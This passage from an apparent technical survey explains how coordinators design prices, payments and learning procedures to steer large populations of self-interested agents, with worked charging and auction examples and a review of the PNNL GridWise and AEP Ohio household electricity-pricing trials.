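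### Agents who share the social objective

Huang and colleagues ask how agents should act if they all want to minimise the total cost. Computing the exact optimum would require every agent to know every other agent's state. Huang and colleagues instead vary one agent's plan while holding the others' fixed, and add up the effects on everybody. The effect on any one other agent is tiny, but the sum over all N − 1 of them matters. Each agent then minimises its own cost plus this social impact, taking the path of the average as given, and the consistency condition determines that path.

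In the one-period example, suppose that the agents split the supply cost equally. A self-interested agent hardly affects its share of ½m², so it takes 6 units, and everyone has a cost of 18. A cooperative agent takes into account that each unit it takes adds m to the total supply cost, so it minimises ½(x − 6)² + m·x and takes 3. The marginal-cost price leads a self-interested agent to solve the same problem, because it charges the agent for the supply cost it adds.

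The cooperative strategies use only an agent's own state and a function it can compute in advance, and they approach the optimum as the population grows. Huang and Yang (2020), in *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Social Optimization*, show that the loss per agent shrinks like 1/N, whereas the 2012 paper's method guarantees only 1/√N. They also distinguish social optimisation from the problem in which a single decision maker controls a typical agent and thereby changes the whole distribution. That model usually assumes identical agents, while social optimisation allows them to differ. Most of this work concerns very large populations, but *Decentralized Strategies for Finite Population LQG Social Control* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for finite ones.

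Li, Zhang and Zhao (2016), in *On Social Optima of Non-Cooperative Mean Field Games*, contrast the cooperative approach with their own, which starts from self-interested agents and gives an exact optimum for a finite number of them. However, a self-interested agent may still gain up to ε by deviating from the optimal plan.

### Turning an equilibrium into an optimum

Li and colleagues look for the welfare function that a given game's equilibrium optimises. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the game while keeping the welfare function fixed. It adds to each agent's cost λ times that agent's marginal effect on the population's average cost, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives the original game, and at λ = 1, under regularity conditions, self-interested agents behave exactly as a social planner would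 want.

If the agents in the example split the supply cost equally, the added term is λ·m·(x − m). An agent pays if it takes more than the average and receives money if it takes less, and the payments sum to zero. Each agent takes 6 − λm units, so the average m is 6/(1 + λ).

| λ | Units per agent | Total cost per head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 |
| ¼ | 4.8 | 12.24 |
| ½ | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |

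A regulator who doesn't want to change everyone's costs suddenly could raise λ in steps. Carmona and colleagues prove that, under a monotonicity condition, the total cost never rises as λ increases. They also design a different payment rule that gives agents the same remaining cost from every state as the social optimum does, but doesn't make them behave as they would at that optimum. This rule would not help an operator whose network is overloaded, because the load depends on how agents behave.

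Without such payments, the optimum is unstable. If everybody in the example takes 3 units and splits the supply cost, a single agent can lower its cost from 9 to 4.5 by taking 6 units instead. The price of instability, as Carmona and colleagues define it, is the most a single agent can save by deviating. If a fifth of the agents take 6 units, the average rises to 3.6. Each of them then has a cost of 6.48, while each agent that still takes 3 units has a cost of 10.98.

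### Repeated auctions with bidders who are still learning

In *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning*, Iyer, Johari and Sundararajan apply the same idea to a market where the mean field is a distribution of bids. A seller offers identical items one after another in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do not know what an item is worth to them, and they learn a little each time they win. An advertiser, for example, learns how often clicks lead to sales only by buying clicks.

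In an exact equilibrium, each bidder must form beliefs about all its rivals and predict how they would respond to each of its bids. In the mean-field version, a bidder treats the distribution of rival bids as fixed, and in equilibrium the bidders' best strategies must reproduce this distribution. Treating the distribution as fixed rules out the contingent deviations of the previous section by assumption, because no bidder tracks individual rivals.

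The best strategy is to bid what Iyer and colleagues call the conjoint valuation, which is the bidder's current expected value plus the expected benefit of one more observation. Suppose there are two auctions, and the highest rival bid is 6 in each. The item is worth 10 or 0 to a new bidder, with equal probability, and winning once reveals which. The expected value is 5, so a bidder who considered only the first auction would bid 5 and lose. But a bidder who wins and learns that the value is 10 gains 4 in the second auction, so the information is worth 2 on average. The bidder therefore bids 7, wins at a price of 6 and expects to gain 1 over the two auctions.

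Iyer and colleagues prove that a mean-field equilibrium exists and that it approximates rational behaviour in large markets. If all bidders but one follow the equilibrium strategy, the most the remaining bidder can gain by deviating tends to zero as the market grows. Under some conditions, the seller's expected revenue is the same whether the auctions are second-price, first-price or all-pay.

A reserve price, the lowest price a seller will accept, discourages learning. In the example, a seller who sees bids of 7 might set a reserve of 7. The new bidder would then gain at most 3 by winning the second auction, so the information would be worth 1.5. The new bidder's bid would fall to 6.5, and the seller would lose the sale. In Iyer and colleagues' computations, sellers who took learning into account when setting a reserve gained up to 15 to 30 per cent more from the reserve than sellers who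 ignored learning.

### What everyone has to know

In a mean-field equilibrium, neither the coordinator nor any agent needs to know another individual's type, but someone must know the distribution of types, because it determines the average path. In the model of Huang and colleagues, each agent uses the distribution of the dynamic parameters to compute the average path in advance, and then acts on its own state. If the targets in the one-period example differ and the price is the marginal cost, the average purchase is half the average target, so the agents need to know only the average target. In models that are not linear-quadratic, they may need the whole distribution.

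Agents who are wrong about the distribution will make the wrong plan. For example, if they think the average target is 6 when it is 7, they expect a price of 3, take 4 units on average and then face a price of 4. The total cost is 12.5 per head instead of 12.25. In the auctions, the platform can give agents the information they lack. Iyer and colleagues cite Google's bid simulator, which uses past data to estimate how often an advertisement would appear at a given bid.

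Laurière and colleagues note that the standard theory also assumes identical agents who interact only through the distribution. Li and colleagues allow each agent to have its own cost function, but computing the equilibrium then requires the average response of that specific population. An aggregator that controls a quarter of the cars fits neither model, because it moves the average by itself. Common shocks make the average random. Huang and Yang include them in their cooperative model, where each agent responds to its own state and the current path of the average.

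## How the coordinator computes the prices or rules

In the charging example, we found the first-period price of 2 with two lines of algebra, using the owners' demand functions, which a real coordinator does not know. It can ask every agent for a full report and solve one large optimisation problem, or announce trial prices and adjust them until demand fits. It can also simulate a population, search for a rule that works well in the simulation and then use it. The table compares the three methods for a day with 24 hourly prices.

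| | Full reports | Price adjustment | Search over rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each agent sends | 73 numbers, once (linear-quadratic model) | 24 planned purchases per round | nothing beforehand, then bids or actions |
| What the coordinator computes | all prices in one calculation | total demand and new prices in every round | the equilibrium of a simulated population, for every rule it tries |
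| Guarantee | the efficient plan, if the reports are true and prices can support it | prices that approach the efficient ones, if agents answer honestly and have convex problems | a rule that does well in equilibrium, though perhaps not the best one |
| What one agent can gain by gaming it | order 1/N² in the charging example | order 1/N if agents can change their answers at the end | order 1/√N by leaving the equilibrium strategy, which may itself involve lying |

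### One round of full reports

In the linear-quadratic model of Li and colleagues, the coordinator can use the 73 reported numbers to write each owner's demand as a linear function of the prices. It adds up these functions over all owners, so the rest of the calculation is the same size for any population. It then finds the prices by solving one linear equation for each full period. Each equation contains at most three prices, so a computer solves 24 of them almost instantly.

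The coordinator must also find which periods are full. In the charging example, prices of 1 and 1 overload the first period. Treating only that period as full gives prices of 2 and 1, at which the second period still has spare capacity. With more periods, a standard solver for quadratic problems identifies the full ones. For nonlinear dynamics, Li and colleagues define the prices as the solution of an optimisation problem but give no method for finding it.

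Computing pivot payments takes one more optimisation than there are agents, so 10,001 for 10,000 owners. Zhang and Vasal reduce the work by using only the share of agents who report each type, so the size of the problem depends on the number of types. The saving is large only when there are few possible types. In their version for several periods, the operator collects new reports and recomputes the allocation in every period. For N agents, the most any of them can gain by lying still falls like 1/N², nobody does worse by joining, and the operator needs no subsidy.

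A full report also reveals private details about a household, such as when its members leave home and how badly they need the car. If the coordinator instead announces trial prices, each household reports only what it would buy at those prices.

### Adjusting prices until demand fits

The coordinator announces a price for each period, and every owner answers with the purchases they would make. If the owners together want more than the capacity of a period, the coordinator raises its price:

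new price = old price + step size × (average demand − capacity per owner).

If there is spare capacity, the same formula lowers the price, but never below the marginal cost of supply. In the charging example, average first-period demand is 5 − p₁ when the second-period price is 1. With a step size of 0.5, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | First-period price | Demand per owner | Demand above capacity |
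|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 3.125 | 0.125 |

The second period has spare capacity throughout, so its price stays at 1. The first period's price moves half of the remaining distance to 2 in each round and is within 0.01 of 2 after seven adjustments.

A step of 2 is too large, because the price would jump between 1 and 3 forever. A coordinator who does not know how strongly demand responds can use shrinking steps. Li and colleagues, in their paper on mean-field games, prove convergence if the steps tend to zero but their sum grows without limit. Steps of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on meet this condition, but the price then needs 99 adjustments to come within 0.01 of 2. Steps of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on shrink too fast, and the price stalls at about 1.71.

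Their version also covers supply that responds to the price, by replacing capacity in the formula with the quantity that the virtual supplier from the previous section would choose at the trial price. Convergence requires that each agent's problem is convex and that prices do not fall as the population average rises. With the 1,000 identical dishwashers from earlier, the price would settle near 5, but planned demand would keep jumping between 2,000 units and none.

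Because the agents solve their own problems at the same time, the computing time per round does not depend on the size of the population. But the number of rounds can be large when there are many periods. Suppose all 24 hours are full and the cars are like those in the example. If all the prices are too low by the same amount, owners overbuy only in the last hour, so the correction must move back one hour at a time. With a step of 0.5, about the largest at which the prices still converge, the slowest part of the error takes about 1,100 rounds to shrink tenfold. An owner would send 26,400 numbers in that time, compared with 73 in a full report.

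The coordinator can work through the rounds before anyone charges a car. If it instead adjusts the price once a day as people charge, the overloads actually happen. In the example, demand exceeds the network's capacity by a third on the first day, a sixth on the second and a twelfth on the third.

### The alternating direction method of multipliers

Li and colleagues reduce the number of rounds with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Each agent still minimises its own cost plus the bill at the trial price, but adds the penalty

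(ρ/2)·(new answer − target)².

The target is the agent's last answer minus the current excess demand per agent. The coordinator then raises the price by ρ times the new excess. In the charging example with ρ = 1, owners who last asked for 4 units have a target of 3. They ask for 3.5 units at a price of 1 and 3.25 units at the next price, 1.5. The prices are the same as in the table, but the excess demand is half as large in every round.

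For convex problems, ADMM converges for any positive ρ, whereas plain price adjustment fails to converge if the step is too large. When the owners are identical, a larger ρ always makes ADMM converge faster here. When they differ, a large ρ keeps each owner close to their last answer, so they take longer to reach the right individual plans.

Li and colleagues tested ADMM on 100 simulated electric cars with random battery sizes and charging limits, over 36 five-minute periods. ADMM settled after about 50 rounds, compared with about 100 for Mann iteration, in which the coordinator announces an average plan and moves it part of the way towards the average of the agents' responses. For linear-quadratic games, Mann iteration is the same as price adjustment with a rescaled step. In the test, the overall size of the average plan settled early under Mann iteration while the plan itself was still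 changing, so a coordinator who watched only the size would have stopped too soon.

### Why agents may distort their interim answers

An owner can answer every round as if their first-period target were lower than it is. If the coordinator enforces the final answers, the owner gets the same result as from sending a false report. With 100 owners, the most an owner can gain from such a lie is only 0.00045.

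With several rounds, owners can also tell lies that they could not express in a single report. Suppose the owners know which round is the last, and one of 100 owners asks for nothing until then. The price settles at 1.97 instead of 2, and in the last round that owner honestly asks for 3.03 units. The owner gains 0.09, about 200 times as much as from the best consistent lie, because they pay the lower price without giving up any charging. The network ends up 1 per cent over capacity. If all the owners do this, the price stays at 1 and they all ask for 4 units in the last round, a third more than the network can supply.

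The coordinator can look for inconsistent answers. This owner asked for nothing at a price of 1 but for 3 units at a price of 1.97, which no owner with a concave valuation would do. Zhong and Angeli (2025) base a mechanism on this kind of check in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*. In their setting, agents on a network exchange messages with their neighbours to find the decision that minimises their total cost. An agent can follow every step of the procedure correctly but use a false cost function, which is very hard to detect.

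They start from a distributed version of pivot payments. The agents run the procedure once all together, then once more for each agent with that agent left out. A central authority takes the median of the agents' final answers in each run, asks the agents for their costs under these outcomes, and computes the payments. If every agent must use the same cost function in every run, using the true one is an ε-dominant strategy, and ε tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

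The guarantee fails if agents can use different functions in different runs. In the run without agent i, another agent can claim that the outcome would suit it extremely well. This makes i's presence look very harmful to the others and raises i's payment. The lie does not change the liar's own payment, but Zhong and Angeli assume that agents like to harm others when doing so does not hurt themselves. They show that in every pure-strategy equilibrium only one agent takes part, and that agent decides alone.

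Zhong and Angeli repair the mechanism by collecting the slopes of the agents' cost functions as the procedure runs. A filter checks whether all the slopes from one agent could belong to a single convex function, and the agent pays a penalty that grows with the mismatch. They prove that agents then have an incentive to take part and follow the procedure, in the limit of many steps. The proof covers only agents who choose their functions before the start, so it does not cover an agent who changes its answers in the last round.

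### Searching for a rule in a simulated population

A coordinator that knows roughly what the population looks like can do most of the computation before the market opens. It picks a family of rules with adjustable parameters θ, such as a toll for each hour, and searches for the parameters that give the best result once the agents have reached equilibrium. The search is hard because each change in θ changes the equilibrium, and finding even one equilibrium among many agents can take a great deal of computation.

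Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, replace the agents with a mean field. Their algorithm, adjoint mean-field incentive design (AMID), repeats the following steps:

1. Take the current θ and give every possible action a score for each state and period. Agents choose actions with higher scores more often.
2. Simulate how the population moves under these choices, and compute how much each action is worth to a single agent.
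3. Mix these values into the scores and go back to step 2. After several hundred repetitions, the choices are close to an equilibrium. This procedure is called online mirror descent.
4. Evaluate the coordinator's objective, such as revenue or congestion, at the final choices.
5. Go back through the repetitions from last to first and add up how a small change in θ would have affected the objective through each of them.
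6. Change θ in the direction that improves the objective.

The one-period example from the previous section illustrates step 5. Agents who want 6 units each pay the average supply cost of m/2 per unit plus a toll θ, where m is the average purchase. In each repetition, m moves halfway to the amount agents want at the current price, 6 − θ − m/2. Without a toll, m goes from 0 to 3, 3.75 and 3.94 and approaches 4. At m = 4, one more unit per agent would raise the total cost by 2 per head. Through the last repetition, a small rise in the toll lowers m by half that rise, which changes the cost at a rate of −1. The repetition before contributes −0.25, because three quarters of its effect has faded by the end, and the one before that contributes −0.06. The sum over all repetitions is −1.33, so the coordinator should raise the toll. If it recalculates this rate each time and raises θ by 0.75 times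 its size, the toll goes from 0 to 1, 1.33 and 1.44 and approaches 1.5. Agents then take 3 units at a price of 3, which is the efficient outcome.

One backward pass gives the effect of every parameter, even for a rule with hundreds of thousands of them. Standard software for such derivatives stores every intermediate result of every repetition. AMID needs only the scores, and can store those of every twentieth repetition out of 400 and recompute the rest. Corecco and colleagues report that this reduces memory use by up to 80 per cent, but their measurements show larger reductions for longer auctions. Memory use fell from 2,760 to 560 megabytes with five rounds of bidding, and by 95 per cent, from 16,960 to 826 megabytes, with 25 rounds. With 50 rounds, the standard method needed more memory than one high-end graphics processor had, while AMID used 1,076 megabytes. AMID was only slightly faster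 with 25 rounds, taking 0.67 seconds per pass instead of 0.71.

A rule computed for a mean field also has to work for a finite population. Corecco and colleagues prove that if payoffs and movements change smoothly with the population, both the most an agent can gain by leaving the equilibrium strategy and the coordinator's shortfall from the computed result shrink at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. Auctions are not smooth, since a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into a winner, but the same rate holds for them under a technical condition, which is met if bidders get a small reward for randomising. In the worst case, though, the errors grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

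### Tests on a crowded beach and in repeated auctions

In one experiment, a crowd spread evenly along a beach moves left, moves right or stays put in each period. People want to be near the bar and away from others. The coordinator may charge between 0 and ½ for each spot and wants to reduce crowding, measured by an exponential penalty on density. AMID found prices that lowered this penalty. In the previous section's beach example, prices could not improve the outcome because the objective was the bathers' own total reward.

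The auctions sold many identical items over several rounds to bidders with 100 possible valuations. A neural network with about 200,000 parameters decided how many items to sell in each round and what the winners paid. Its inputs were the round, the distribution of bids and the number of items left. Corecco and colleagues used three settings:

- four rounds, with items for 80 per cent of the bidders, evenly spread valuations and winners who leave;
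- four rounds with the same supply, but mostly low valuations that change between rounds;
- five rounds, with items for between 60 and 120 per cent of the bidders, random initial valuations, and winners who return with a probability of 30 per cent per round.

AMID raised more revenue than a first-price auction in all three cases, and more than three search methods that do not compute exact gradients. With about 100 bidders, actual revenue was already very close to the mean-field prediction.

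These rules need not make truthful reporting optimal. Bids and valuations come from the same 100 numbers, so bidders could bid truthfully, but Corecco and colleagues search only for the rule with the highest revenue in equilibrium, where bidders may bid less than the items are worth to them. By the revelation principle, the coordinator could collect valuations and place the equilibrium bids on the bidders' behalf, which would make truthful reporting nearly optimal. This works only if the real population resembles the simulated one. In the third setting, the network is not given the distribution of valuations and has to infer it from the bids. A coordinator that wants the efficient plan would have to maximise total welfare instead of revenue. The search can also stop at a rule that small changes cannot improve, even if a larger change would.

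### Designing payments from matrix inequalities

A coordinator can also choose a payment formula whose coefficients determine its properties. *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei, 2026) studies a one-time allocation of several limited resources among agents. Each agent requests a quantity of every resource, proposes a price for it, and receives the quantity it requested. Its payment is a quadratic function of all agents' proposed prices and requested quantities.

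The coordinator wants a unique, efficient Nash equilibrium in which payments sum to zero and no agent would rather stay out. Garjani and colleagues translate each requirement into conditions on the coefficients. Some are simple equations, and others are linear matrix inequalities, which require that a matrix built from the coefficients have no positive eigenvalues. Standard software can solve these conditions, and Garjani and colleagues also give a closed-form solution. Under their formula, an agent loses money if its proposed price differs from the others', so all agents propose the same price in equilibrium. In a large population, each agent then pays about the shadow price times the amount by which its share exceeds an equal one. If the shadow price is 1 and half the agents take 4 units while the other half take 2, each agent taking 4 pays about 1 and each agent taking 2 receives about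 1.

This combination of properties is possible because the solution concept is Nash equilibrium. Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy, and each agent's best message depends on the others' messages, so the agents need a way to find the equilibrium. In each round, the coordinator announces the totals of the quantities and prices. Because travel times and electricity costs vary, each agent estimates its average satisfaction from random samples, then moves part of the way towards its best response. The expected squared distance to the equilibrium tends to zero, provided that the number of samples grows by a constant percentage per round and that the responses to any two sets of messages are no further apart than the messages themselves.

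Garjani and colleagues simulated 50 drivers who chose routes and charging stations in a model of Sioux Falls with 76 road segments and six stations. The relative distance from the efficient plan fell to 10⁻⁷ within 400 rounds. Each driver sends 164 numbers per round, or 65,600 over 400 rounds. If the sample size grew by 4 per cent per round, it would be 6.5 million times as large after 400 rounds, so this precision would require very large samples. The payments sum to zero only once the agents reach the equilibrium, and the convergence proof assumes that everybody follows the learning steps.

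### Steering agents who are still adjusting

Agents in a new market may take weeks to settle, and a coordinator can use payments to influence where they end up. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* studies agents who keep changing their actions in whatever direction raises their own current payoff. A regulator makes money transfers between them that always sum to zero, and aims to maximise welfare without leaving anybody worse off than at a baseline, such as the equilibrium without transfers.

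One of the paper's examples has two agents with the payoffs

f₁ = −(x₁ − 4)² − x₂² + 2x₁x₂ and f₂ = −(x₂ − 4)² − 2x₁x₂.

Left alone, they settle at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, with payoffs of 0 and −16. The total is highest at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, where the payoffs are 12 and −20, so the second agent would lose 4. Suppose the first agent pays the second

8 + 4(x₁ − 4) + 4(x₂ − 2).

The action-dependent terms make (4, 2) the new equilibrium, and the agents reach it by following their own payoffs. The constant 8 splits the gain so that they end up with 4 and −12, each better off by 4.

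With three or more agents, the regulator can reach the highest welfare possible among states where the agents' total payoff is at least the baseline total. With two agents, the regulator has fewer options, because whatever one receives the other must pay. The regulator may give some agents more weight than others in its measure of welfare. If the weights differ too much, the best reachable state has the same total payoff as the baseline, and no agent ends up better off, including the favoured one.

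The regulator must learn the agents' payoff functions in some other way before using the method, but it does not need to know how fast the agents adjust. The proofs also assume that agents are short-sighted, so they do not cover an agent that changes its behaviour to influence later transfers.

When a market has several equilibria, steering can also mean choosing among them. Corecco and colleagues cite work on steering agents whose learning rules do about as well over time as the best fixed action, and an extension to mean-field games. The bus from the previous section, where a ride is worth 4 and the fare falls from 5 to 1 as the bus fills, shows why a temporary guarantee may be enough. If commuters expect this week's fare to equal last week's, an empty bus stays empty. If the company guarantees a fare of at most 3.99 for one week, everybody rides and the fare falls to 1. The company never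 has to honour the guarantee and can withdraw it the next week, because commuters then expect a fare of 1.

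## Tests with household electricity use

Engineers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy research centre, have twice worked with power companies to run a market in which the electricity price for real households changed every five minutes. The first trial took place in Washington and Oregon in 2006 and 2007, and the second in Ohio in 2013. The trials mostly used heaters and air conditioners, whose state is the room temperature. Neither trial included electric cars or home batteries.

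### How a thermostat turns temperature into a bid

*Pacific Northwest GridWise Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) reports on the first trial. The researchers hoped for 200 homes and recruited 112, which they divided into four groups of roughly equal size. One group paid a fixed price, one paid more during set peak hours (a time-of-use tariff), one paid the five-minute market price, and one was a control group. The market also included five municipal water pumps, an office building and several generators. The sites were far apart, but the researchers treated them as if a single local power line, or feeder, supplied them all, and they could set its capacity to any level.

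The market was a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers bid. In each round, the coordinator offered the feeder's capacity at the wholesale price plus a small premium, and generators offered more power at their running costs. Demand from lights, refrigerators and other appliances outside the project's control counted as a bid of $9,999 per MWh, so they always ran. The market price was the one at which supply met demand. While the feeder had spare capacity, the price stayed close to the wholesale price. When the feeder was full, the price rose until enough appliances switched off or a generator started.

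Each household on the market price chose a target temperature for each part of the day and a comfort setting from a list. Software then worked out the bids. For an air conditioner, the bid was

P_bid = P_avg + kσ·(T − T_set)/|T_lim − T_set|.

Here T is the room's temperature and T_set is the target. T_lim is the highest temperature the household accepts if the room is too warm, or the lowest if it is too cool. P_avg and σ are the average and standard deviation of the price over the last 24 hours, and k is larger for households that prefer comfort to savings. Once the market had cleared at a price P, the thermostat moved its target to

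T_set + (P − P_avg)·|T_lim − T_set|/(kσ)

and then worked like any other thermostat.

Suppose a household wants 74°F, accepts up to 78°F and has k = 2, and the price has averaged $50 with a standard deviation of $10. If the room is at 76°F, the bid is $60. At a market price of $65, the target moves to 77°F and the air conditioner stays off. At $55, the target is 75°F and the air conditioner runs. A room that isn't cooled gets warmer, which raises its bid in the next round, so the air conditioners take turns running.

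The water heaters had no temperature sensor on which to base a bid, so they switched off at random, with a probability that rose with the price. At a price one standard deviation above the average, a heater on a middle setting had a 34 per cent chance of switching off. At or below the average price, no heater switched off.

### Holding the feeder to its limit

In more than 100,000 rounds, the power drawn through the feeder exceeded the limit only once, for five minutes, when demand from the uncontrolled appliances alone exceeded the total supply. The limit was then 500 kilowatts (kW), one of three used over the year, and the excess was 20 kW, or 4 per cent. The project's report incorrectly gives the excess as 0.2 per cent.

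| Feeder limit | Period | Change in peak demand | Cut in peak power through the feeder, including the effect of generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 kW | April to September 2006 | about +5% | no estimate |
| 500 kW | September to December 2006 | up to −20% | 30% |
| 750 kW | December 2006 to March 2007 | about −5% | 19% |

Hammerstrom and colleagues could not explain the increase in the first period, when the limit was too high to matter.

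The other two relied heavily on generators. At the 500 kW limit, the supply that cleared the market peaked at 901 kW, so about 400 kW of it came from generators. Apart from one 30 kW microturbine, the generators that sold power in this market existed only in the project's software. The controlled appliances in the price-responsive homes totaled only about 75 kW.

The estimates of peak reduction also depend on a calculation of how much the appliances would have used at the average price, which the project worked out from the bids and compared with actual demand. The project had no second feeder without a market to check this calculation against. Another weakness is that 20 to 45 per cent of the expected meter readings were missing, depending on the group. The project left out of each round any home whose meter had not reported in the previous five minutes, so the limit held for measured demand,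 which was less than the homes' total demand.

The market worked least well during a week of severe weather in December, when limiting demand on the feeder mattered most. Few homes were warm enough to wait for heat, so demand stayed close to what it would have been without the market.

### What households saved

The GridWise project left households' electricity bills unchanged and gave each household an account. It filled the account every month with an amount based on past consumption and deducted the cost of the household's electricity at its contract price. Households kept what was left, which averaged about $150 over the project.

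| Contract | Average use per day | Saving relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 47 kWh | – |
| Fixed price | 49 kWh | 2% |
| Time of use | 39 kWh | 30% |
| Five-minute price | 47 kWh | 27% |

The households on the five-minute price used as much electricity as the control group and saved money by using it at cheaper times. In the period with the tightest limit, their heating used 14.2 kWh per day, compared with an estimated 12.2 kWh at a constant price, because the thermostats heated the homes in the early morning when power was cheap. The software compared the current price with the recent average and made no forecasts, but the price happened to be low every night.

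These savings come from about 30 homes per group, and people had stated which contract they preferred before the project assigned them, so the groups may have differed from the start. The project also adjusted the accounts to keep average payments near the promised level and never let a balance go below zero, so even households that did badly under the market price lost none of their own money.

The Ohio trial used the market price to calculate households' real bills. In *AEP Ohio gridSMART Demonstration Project Real-Time Pricing Demonstration Analysis*, Widergren, Subbarao and colleagues (2014) studied 192 households with air conditioners between June and September 2013. The power company, American Electric Power (AEP), ran a separate market on each of four feeders. According to *Customer Engagement in AEP gridSMART Residential Transactive System* (2014), the state regulator had approved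 the tariff, and the company promised that nobody's annual bill would be higher than under the flat rate.

The households' average bill was about 5 per cent lower than that of a control group with similar past consumption, although they used slightly more energy. Part of the saving came from payments for cutting demand during 96 test events, in which the company pretended that a feeder was full. In a simulation, the average monthly bill fell by $5.11, but $1.96 of this would have come from the change of tariff even without any response to prices. In July, when wholesale prices were higher than expected, the simulated bills rose by $8.01 even for households that responded.

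The evidence on the company's wholesale costs is weaker. On days without test events, the households on the market price used 1.9 per cent more energy than the control group, and this energy cost 0.7 per cent more. When Widergren and colleagues corrected for extra cooling that the previous day's events had caused, energy use was 5.3 per cent lower and its cost 5.0 per cent lower. The correction is larger than the saving. Also, only 50 of the 122 days had usable data. Their simulation, which did not need the correction, gave reductions of 1.2 per cent in energy and 2.5 per cent in cost.

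### Demand that rebounds or moves together

A price change can create a new peak by making many appliances switch at once. In GridWise, the time-of-use tariff set the same peak hours for everybody, which caused abrupt jumps in demand when those hours started and ended. On autumn weekends, when people got up later than the tariff was designed for, it may have delayed the peak and made it higher. The five-minute price made demand smoother but did not prevent rebounds. When the project raised the feeder limit in December, demand stayed above normal for nearly half a day while the homes caught up on heating.

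In Widergren and colleagues' simulations, the reduction also wore off during long events. After about four hours with a feeder limit, the rooms had warmed so much that demand had nearly returned to its earlier level. Demand overshot once the event ended, and most air conditioners did not return to normal until seven hours after the event began. Among real households, at most 5 per cent overrode their thermostats in any two-hour event, but up to 10 per cent did so in four-hour events.

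The Ohio thermostats had a further problem because they judged prices against the last 24 hours. Suppose the price is normally $40 but rises to $1,000 for two hours during an event. The 24-hour average then becomes $120 and the standard deviation about $265. For the rest of the day, $40 is below the average, so the thermostat in the earlier example lowers its target by 0.6°F. Even a price of $80, which would normally switch the air conditioner off, now lowers the target by 0.3°F. The households in the trial cooled their homes below their chosen temperatures for a day after each event, and Widergren and colleagues corrected for this extra cooling.

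The same feature weakens the case for calling the result efficient, because the argument for a common price assumes that a household's value for a cooler room is a fixed amount of money. Here, the bid for the same room at the same temperature could be very different on consecutive days, depending only on recent prices.

Coffman, Bušić and Barooah (2021), in *A unified framework for coordination of thermostatically controlled loads*, point out a more general problem with controlling appliances by changing their target temperatures. The change may be too small for a thermostat's sensor to detect, or so large that people become uncomfortable. They propose that the grid operator broadcast the probability of switching on or off at each temperature. Each appliance then chooses at random, much like GridWise's water heaters, so a large group responds smoothly. The rule also keeps every room within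 its temperature limits and prevents compressors from restarting too soon. Coffman and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. It uses no prices, so it gives people no reason to take part or to report their needs honestly.

### From a few hundred homes to a whole grid

The Ohio trial was too small for its participants to set the price. Widergren and colleagues give the example of a feeder that carries 3,000 kW, of which the market controls 100 kW. Uncontrolled demand fluctuated by more than the controlled part, so a limit just below current demand did not reliably trigger a response. The company therefore set the limits 10 per cent below current demand, a larger cut than the households could make. The market then cleared either at the base price or at the highest price the rules allowed. The trial showed how air conditioners react to very high prices, but not whether the price can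 settle at a level that keeps demand just within the limit.

Widergren and colleagues use simulation to study larger numbers of households. When 35 per cent of households take part, simulated peak demand falls by about 5 per cent in a three-and-a-half-hour event and by nearly 8 per cent in a two-hour event. They describe these results as best cases in some ways, because the simulated operator knew in advance when each peak would come.

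A larger project followed GridWise in the Pacific Northwest. *A Compilation of Success Stories*, from BPA, the region's federal power agency, describes a system for coordinating demand across 11 utilities in five states, with about 80 test cases. Battelle's *Pacific Northwest Smart Grid Demonstration Project Technology Performance Report* (2015) puts the cost at $179 million.

PNNL has since turned to modelling whole regions. In *DSO+T*, Widergren, Bhattarai and colleagues (2022) design a scheme that fits household markets into the existing day-ahead and real-time wholesale markets. pv magazine's *Real time pricing that balances renewables could save 33 billion per year* (2022) reports on a PNNL simulation of Texas in which consumers each set a curve relating their flexibility to price and a service provider combines the curves. The $33 billion is an estimate, scaled up from the Texas results,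 of what such markets could save across the United States if automated devices responded as the model assumes.

### Bids that follow from the room's physics

In their paper on air conditioners, Li and colleagues object that both trials used rule-of-thumb bidding and pricing, which can exceed the feeder limit and waste power. A GridWise bid depends on the room's temperature but not on how fast that temperature is changing or whether the air conditioner is already running. The coordinator still treats the bid as a commitment to run for the next five minutes at any price up to the bid.

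The household in the earlier example shows why this goes wrong. Its room is at 76°F and its bid is $60. Suppose the air conditioner is running and would cool the room to 75.6°F within five minutes. Like most thermostats, this one allows a deviation of half a degree from the target before it switches. At a price of $61, the target becomes 76.2°F and the machine stops only when the room reaches 75.7°F, which takes three quarters of the period. The coordinator expected the machine to be off, so it underestimated demand. If the machine had been off at the start, the coordinator could have overestimated demand instead. At a price of $59, the machine would start only when the room reached 76.3°F, although the coordinator would expect it to run.

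In the mechanism of Li and colleagues, the thermostat uses a model of the building to predict how long the air conditioner will run at each price. The model tracks the temperature of the air and of the building's mass, such as walls and furniture. In the example, the air conditioner runs for the full five minutes at any price up to $60.50 and not at all at $62.50 or more. Submitting the whole demand curve would take a lot of communication and reveal more about the household, so the thermostat sends only the midpoint, $61.50, and the air conditioner's power draw. In a draughty house where five minutes of cooling lowers the temperature by only 0.1°F, the bid would be $62.25.

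The coordinator sets the price as before, at the marginal cost of supply plus the shadow price of capacity. The capacity limit applies to energy over five minutes rather than power at each moment, because a feeder can briefly carry excess power without overheating.

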